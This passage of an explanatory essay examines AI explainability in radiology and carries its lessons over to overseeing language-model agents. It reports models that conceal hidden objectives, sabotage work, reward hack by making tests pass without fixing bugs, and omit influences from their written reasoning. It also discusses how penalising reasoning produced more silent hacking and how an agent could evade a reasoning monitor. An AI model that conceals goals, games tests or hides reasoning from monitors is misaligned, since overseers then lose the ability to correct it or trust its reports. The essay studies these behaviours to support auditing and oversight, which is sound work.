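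A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis mainly needs a biopsy or another doctor to look at the scan. An explanation of the software is more useful when the complaint is that it treats a whole group unfairly. For example, the biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. An 82-year-old could not have learned this from the heatmap on one X-ray, but a table of results by age would have shown it.

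An explanation that increases trust is welcome only if the software is trustworthy. In the ChestAId experiment, physicians agreed faster with advice that came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. Hospitals don't need heatmaps to tell patients that AI took part in reading their scans, a disclosure that five radiology societies support.

### What the profession proposes

Those societies represent radiologists in the US, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Their joint statement, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, treats explanation and evidence as partly interchangeable. Where a model is hard to explain, regulators may need to ask for stronger proof that it works, such as tests at outside hospitals and prospective studies in settings like those where clinicians will use it. (Oakden-Rayner is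 also one of its authors, so its agreement with Ghassemi and colleagues is not entirely independent.)

This rule is sensible if the stronger proof is the default. Otherwise, it could let a manufacturer offer an attractive heatmap instead of a test at a second hospital. A regulator should ask for less evidence only if the manufacturer has shown that the explanation lets clinicians catch errors, as a visible artery measurement might.

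The societies also want regulators to check submissions for two common gaps: a single accuracy figure with no range, and no description of the conditions in which the software goes wrong. They suggest that hospitals judge the risk of an error by how often it occurs, how likely staff are to notice it, whether they can correct it, and what happens to the patient if they don't. A heatmap can help only with noticing errors, and it doesn't help staff notice a missed cancer when nothing is marked on the screen.

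Savage, Sulam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Medical Imaging*, are more hopeful about explanations. They say a useful explanation must be technically sound, suit the person using it and fit the clinical task. A box on the image is enough for a simple job such as measuring an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Estimating a child's bone age involves no single abnormality to mark, so comparison with similar X-rays may work better. The right format therefore varies too much between products for a regulator to prescribe one.

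They also ask developers to make clear what a highlighted region means. An area of pneumonia is sufficient if the model would make the same prediction from that area alone, and necessary if removing it would change the prediction. In a patient with pneumonia in both lungs, each side might be sufficient and neither necessary. Two maps could then disagree about the left lung because one shows sufficient areas and the other shows necessary ones, and a radiologist would need to know which kind of map is on the screen.

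Savage and colleagues' suggestion that software could adapt explanations to each user's preferences seems riskier. Clinicians have not been good at choosing the explanations that help them. In Kayser's experiment, the format they liked best led to the most over-reliance, so software that learned from those preferences might have become more persuasive without becoming more useful. Savage and colleagues do put technical soundness first, and they want hospitals to recheck explanations as these change.

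In one study, radiologists used a sham aneurysm detector with almost no ability to find aneurysms, and they performed no worse with its heatmaps than with those of a good model. The bad maps did no measurable harm, which is reassuring, but if radiologists are equally accurate with good and bad maps, the good ones were probably not helping much.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites evidence that explanations did not offset biased advice, yet it still includes explainability standards among the conditions for responsible use. Such standards could help if they required manufacturers to test explanations, but requiring only that explanations exist would encourage more untested ones.

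### What a regulator could ask for instead

| Requirement | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation at the site of use | Thresholds or accuracy that fail with local patients and scanners | Shortcuts that also work at that site, and failures in rare conditions |
| Monitoring after release | Sudden changes in the number of flags, or in results after an update | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
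| Reader study with wrong results | Clinicians who follow wrong advice or overlook missed disease | Habits that develop over months of use |
| Evidence of faithfulness | Maps that do not reflect what the model used | Faithful maps that clinicians misread |

Local validation would have caught some of the worst failures in the research on heatmaps. One network missed nearly every case of oedema at Stanford. If a hospital had tested it on 20 old films with oedema, it would have expected about eight flags based on the network's original results, and probably seen none. Smaller differences take more films to detect. With 100 positive films, a measured sensitivity of 90% is still uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. If one film in a hundred shows the disease, a random sample would need about 10,000 films to include 100 positive ones. A hospital can search its old reports for positive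 cases instead, but it will then miss the ones its radiologists overlooked.

Brady and colleagues recommend that hospitals unable to carry out a full evaluation at least compare their patients and scanners with those in the manufacturer's tests. Regulators could make this easier by requiring manufacturers to publish results for each test site. Results pooled across hospitals can be misleading, as they were for Zech's pneumonia model.

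Approval happens once, so regulators also need to know what happens afterwards. Brady and colleagues cite a case in which an update to a breast screening product substantially changed how many women it would recall for further tests, and the threshold needed resetting. They say a hospital can watch for such changes by tracking how often the software reports each finding from month to month, or by regularly running the software on a fixed set of test cases.

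The two methods detect different problems. Unchanged software will normally give the same answers on the fixed cases every time, even if a new scanner has made it unreliable on today's patients. Monthly counts may reveal the scanner's effect, but they can look normal if the software starts to miss real cases and raises an equal number of false alarms. Somebody therefore also has to check a sample of results against the final diagnoses. In a survey that Brady and colleagues cite, a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's accuracy.

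Reader studies should include cases the product got wrong, including missed findings. If natural errors are too rare, planted ones are a reasonable supplement, provided the heatmap shown corresponds to the planted answer. If the product has a heatmap, some readers should use the product without it. This would be more demanding than the studies manufacturers have relied on so far, which compare the whole device with no device.

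Faithfulness tests make sense only for heatmaps presented as explanations, not for marks that a product presents as its findings. A manufacturer that tells radiologists the colours show what influenced the result should publish a randomisation test and a deletion test on the model it sells, using more than one way to fill in the deleted areas. Some manufacturers might remove their heatmaps to avoid the work. On present evidence, most clinicians would lose little, and developers could still use the maps in-house.

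There is disagreement about whether the FDA has the powers for all this. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which came through 510(k) clearance, which assesses a device at one point in time. Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after release, while some stakeholders consider its current powers sufficient. One proposal would exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. No regulator would then check the accuracy evidence for those products before sale, and the hospital's testing could be the first independent check.

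## What does this record teach about overseeing more capable AI?

Four lessons from heatmaps carry over to AI systems that reason in text and act over many steps. Developers should test an oversight tool on faults they have planted, compare it with a simple baseline, retest it where people will use it, and measure how well the person and the AI make decisions together. These lessons also apply to a model's written reasoning, which people treat, like a heatmap, as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning can reveal much more than a heatmap, but training can distort it more easily.

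Many of these systems are language models that work as agents. A programming agent reads a bug report, edits files, runs tests and tries again, perhaps for hundreds of steps. It writes out its reasoning along the way, but the person who assigned the task may read only a summary at the end. Like a radiologist with a flagged film, that person must decide whether to accept a result without knowing how the model reached it.

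### Plant a fault and see who finds it

An inspection may find nothing wrong with a model because the model is sound or because the inspection is poor. Researchers can tell which by planting a known fault and checking whether the inspection finds it, as they did for heatmaps by adding hospital tags and blurred backgrounds to training images.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers and has biases. Anthropic's researchers trained their model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting those biases, even when this did not help the user. One bias concerned an unusual way of naming things in Python code, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective when asked about it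 directly. Building the model took several months.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might provoke the behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A United Nations University account describes sparse autoencoders as a key factor in the teams' success.

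All four teams examined the same faulty model, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A tool can seem to find a fault that isn't there, as when heatmaps highlighted a watermark even for networks that had never learned to use it. But the teams are unlikely to have named a specific objective by luck, so their success is still considerable evidence.

A later test at Anthropic included harmless models. The company ran a lighter version of its pre-release audit on two of these and three models it had trained to sabotage work. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly identified all three sabotaging models. Someone who knew there were three would guess the right ones one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but not overwhelming. The test also covered only basic cases, because the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

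*AuditBench* (2026) provides a much larger set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious. An AI agent investigates each model with different tools, and the researchers count how often it succeeds. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety tests, supports this approach because people often assume audits are reliable without testing them.

How researchers plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the agent did better on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Models trained more effectively not to confess were harder still to audit. A high success rate on one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor guide to success on another, let alone on a fault that arises by itself. But a tool that misses even planted faults offers no reassurance.

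### Compare the tool with something cheaper

In the three-hospital study, heatmaps gave almost no further help in identifying false alarms once the classifier's own confidence was known. For a language model, the simple baseline is to send it many varied prompts and read the replies. To add anything, a tool that examines the model's internal activity has to find faults that this testing would miss.

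The 2025 experiment does not show how much the sparse autoencoders added. The three teams that could use them also had training data, and the fourth team had neither. The result suggests that deeper access helped, but a team with only the training data might have done just as well. To find out, Anthropic would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

AuditBench compares tools more directly. The investigating agent performed best with black-box tools, which need only the model's replies. The most effective of these used other AI models to generate a wide range of prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals also helped sometimes. This result applies to one agent and one collection of planted behaviours, and a more skilled agent might get more out of the internal tools.

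Prompting can miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in an unusual context nobody thinks to try. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a way to find such behaviours by retraining the model on a small, fixed set of prompts and replies while allowing only a limited number of its parameters to change. In controlled tests, this revealed hidden behaviours even without any information about what triggered them. The paper acknowledges that the technique still needs to be compared with other auditing methods. Until then, an auditor cannot tell whether it finds more than a long list of prompts would.

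### Test it again where people will use it

A rule that relates heatmaps to errors at one hospital can give the wrong indication at another, as it did in Hanoi. Similarly, in AuditBench, several tools that performed well in standalone tests did not help an agent find more hidden behaviours during an investigation. The agent has to choose when to use a tool, interpret its output and decide what to try next, and standalone scores don't measure these skills.

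Tests of the models themselves have a related gap. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) concluded that existing benchmarks put too little weight on how a system behaves in use. It scored them on eight aspects of alignment (how well a system does what people want from it), including whether a benchmark rewards the model for asking about an unclear request. A model that answers complete requests well could still do damage when an employee leaves out half the instructions.

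A monitor's errors also accumulate over long tasks. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would be excellent in a test on single replies. Over a task of 200 steps, if the errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on 87% of harmless tasks, and staff would soon start to dismiss the alarms. The monitor therefore needs testing on whole tasks of the length it will face.

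### Measure the person and the AI together

An accurate explanation doesn't help if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the randomised study of 457 clinicians, even plainly misplaced heatmaps did not clearly protect participants from biased advice. Tests of the model alone could not have shown this.

Anthropic's test with the saboteurs measured a person and an AI agent working together, which is the right thing to measure. But nobody did the same audit without the agent, so it is unclear whether the agent improved the person's judgement or only saved time.

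AI agents now also do some of the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that investigate models without a person guiding each step. One of them uncovered the hidden goal in the challenge that Anthropic had given its human teams. In another case, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. Anthropic uses these agents to help audit its own models. A person reading an agent's audit report is in much the same position as a radiologist reading an AI's finding, and is open to the same automation bias.

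The reader studies in radiology suggest how to test for it. Some auditors would work alone and others with the agent's reports, a few of which would wrongly describe a faulty model as sound or a sound one as faulty. The main measure would be how often auditors rejected the incorrect reports while still accepting the correct ones.

### Written reasoning as a window on the model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can be far more specific than a heatmap. A programming agent might write that it can't fix a bug and will alter the test instead, so a supervisor would know to check the test for changes.

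The text can be plausible without being faithful, as with the GPT-4 explanations that radiologists saw. Researchers test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

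In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and found that the models often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. For those hints, a supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence three times out of four.

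Later results are more mixed, partly because it matters which text the supervisor reads. Some models produce a long stretch of reasoning and then a separate, shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a search for keywords found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. *Lie to Me* (2026) found even larger gaps in three models:

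| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

If a company hid these models' reasoning from its staff, the staff would lose nearly all the evidence that a hint had influenced an answer.

The figures depend on the scoring method, as they do in deletion tests of heatmaps. In *Lie to Me*, another language model classified the reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of cases, while an automated pipeline based partly on matching text patterns did so in 82.6%. The two methods differed most on sycophancy hints, which suggest that somebody prefers a certain answer. The reasoning also mentioned these hints less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

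*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to the whole method. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option it had neglected, find good arguments for it and choose it because of them. The written arguments would then be a true account of part of the process. The paper also argues that searching for words can mislead, because a text may mention a hint that had no effect. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

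As the objection shows, the reasoning can still have some value when the disclosure rate is low. But a supervisor most needs to know what the text omits. If an agent recommends a supplier because of a remark planted on a web page, three sound arguments for that supplier do not help anyone discover the remark.

### When training changes the text

A model produces its own written reasoning, so anything in training that rewards or penalises the text can change it. Ordinary heatmaps don't have this weakness, because software computes them from the network by a fixed rule and normal training takes no account of how they will look.

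*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. The model's open discussion of reward hacks fell by 61%, while the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

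The model had not become more honest or better behaved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a great improvement even though hacking had increased.

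This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, and almost two-thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in some way at the end. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the suspicious wording stayed about as common, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

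Developers could create a similar problem with heatmaps if they trained on them. For example, if they penalised a chest X-ray classifier for heatmap colour outside the lungs, the network might learn to keep using the hospital's marker in a way the maps don't show. The maps would then look more plausible, even though the rule that produces them hadn't changed.

Written reasoning has an advantage that partly makes up for this. A model reads its earlier text as it writes the rest, so the text can help produce the answer, whereas a Grad-CAM map is computed after the score and has no effect on it. On a long calculation, a model may be unable to get the right answer without writing down the intermediate steps, which makes those steps hard to fake. On an easy question, the text may have little effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work that examined models' internal activity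 and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

### Do newer tools avoid the mistake?

Interpretability research has moved on since Grad-CAM. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's researchers said they had made a fundamental advance in understanding how language models form their responses.

The best argument for the newer tools is that researchers can use them to find an internal feature that seems to represent a concept, weaken or strengthen it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Deletion tests on heatmaps are also causal, but they remove part of an image and everything in it. If a model had separate features for a chest drain and the edge of a collapsed lung, a researcher could suppress only the drain feature and see how the pneumothorax score changes.

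The teams' success in the 2025 experiment partly supports this view. They identified a specific hidden objective that the model had learned to deny, which is much more than any heatmap study has shown.

The labels given to a network's features can mislead. A person or another AI model looks at examples that activate a feature and gives it a label such as "flattery". The label may fit those examples but miss other things that activate the feature, and a reader is likely to accept it because it makes sense. As with heatmaps, the reader may mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. An intervention can mislead too, because a large change to a feature may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, as a black square on a breast MRI scan did.

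A feature that passes a causal test is therefore better evidence than a heatmap that looks right. But the test shows only that the feature affects a particular behaviour, not that researchers have found every feature that matters. A developer who announces that a model contains no "deception" feature would be making the same mistake as one who trusts a heatmap because it highlights the lungs. AuditBench found that black-box tools worked best, which is another reason not to assume that looking inside a model must be more informative.

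### Checking decisions in Utah

Another approach is to check a system's decisions and give little attention to its explanations. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026. In the pilot, software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit, based on photographs of the face and answers to set questions about their health.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The middle-stage reviews are daily (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). The software can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

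This arrangement has an advantage over heatmaps because the physician judges the prescription against the patient's photographs and records, without having to work out whether an explanation is faithful. Oversight also loosens in steps, so the checks are closest when people know least about how the software performs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a related pilot for renewing psychiatric medicines requires physicians to agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine).

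Rare errors can easily get through review. Suppose the acne software recommended a harmful treatment to one patient in 500. The chance that no such patient appeared would be 82% among the first 100 patients and 37% among the first 500. Once only a sample is reviewed, the chance of catching an error depends largely on the sample's size. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in another Utah pilot, where Doctronic's software renews prescriptions, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% are sampled after that. If five harmful prescriptions went out during the sampling stage, the sample would have a 59% chance of missing all of them. Later review may also come too late for a patient who has already used the prescription.

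The reviews measure how often clinicians agree with the software, and that rate may be inflated. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations. If they saw each recommendation before forming their own opinion, automation bias could account for some of that agreement. Physicians could choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the software's choice, which would give a fairer figure. A physician who sees only the same photographs as the software may also make the same mistake, such as taking another skin condition for acne.

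A weekly sample of prescriptions also leaves out people whom the software turned away. If it wrongly told someone that their acne was too severe for the service, there would be no prescription for a physician to review. Reviewing a separate sample of refusals would help. Radiologists face a similar difficulty when the software fails to mark a cancer.

A reviewer's agreement with a renewal on the day is also weak evidence of how the patient will fare later. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients in the Doctronic pilot who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years, and it recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Each renewal could look reasonable to a reviewer even when the patient should have changed medicines long ago. Following up a random group of patients after, say, three months would be a better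 test than reviewing more prescriptions.

It also matters who checks the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring its own service, but requires the company to share data for outside validation and bars it from excluding liability for harm in its terms of service. Doctronic's early results came from reviews by its own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to the basic design, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional as such pilots advance.

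Occasional review is defensible for mild acne because the decisions are similar, there are few treatments to choose from and most mistakes are reversible. It is not enough for an agent that can delete a company's files or transfer its money, because one bad action outside the reviewed sample could do more harm than thousands of good ones could offset. Deletions and transfers need approval in advance, however well the agent has done so far. For the rest of its work, a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning could flag suspicious tasks for a person to check, as long as the person also checks a random sample of the tasks it didn't flag. Otherwise, nobody would know if the agent had stopped writing down the reasoning that the monitor would flag.
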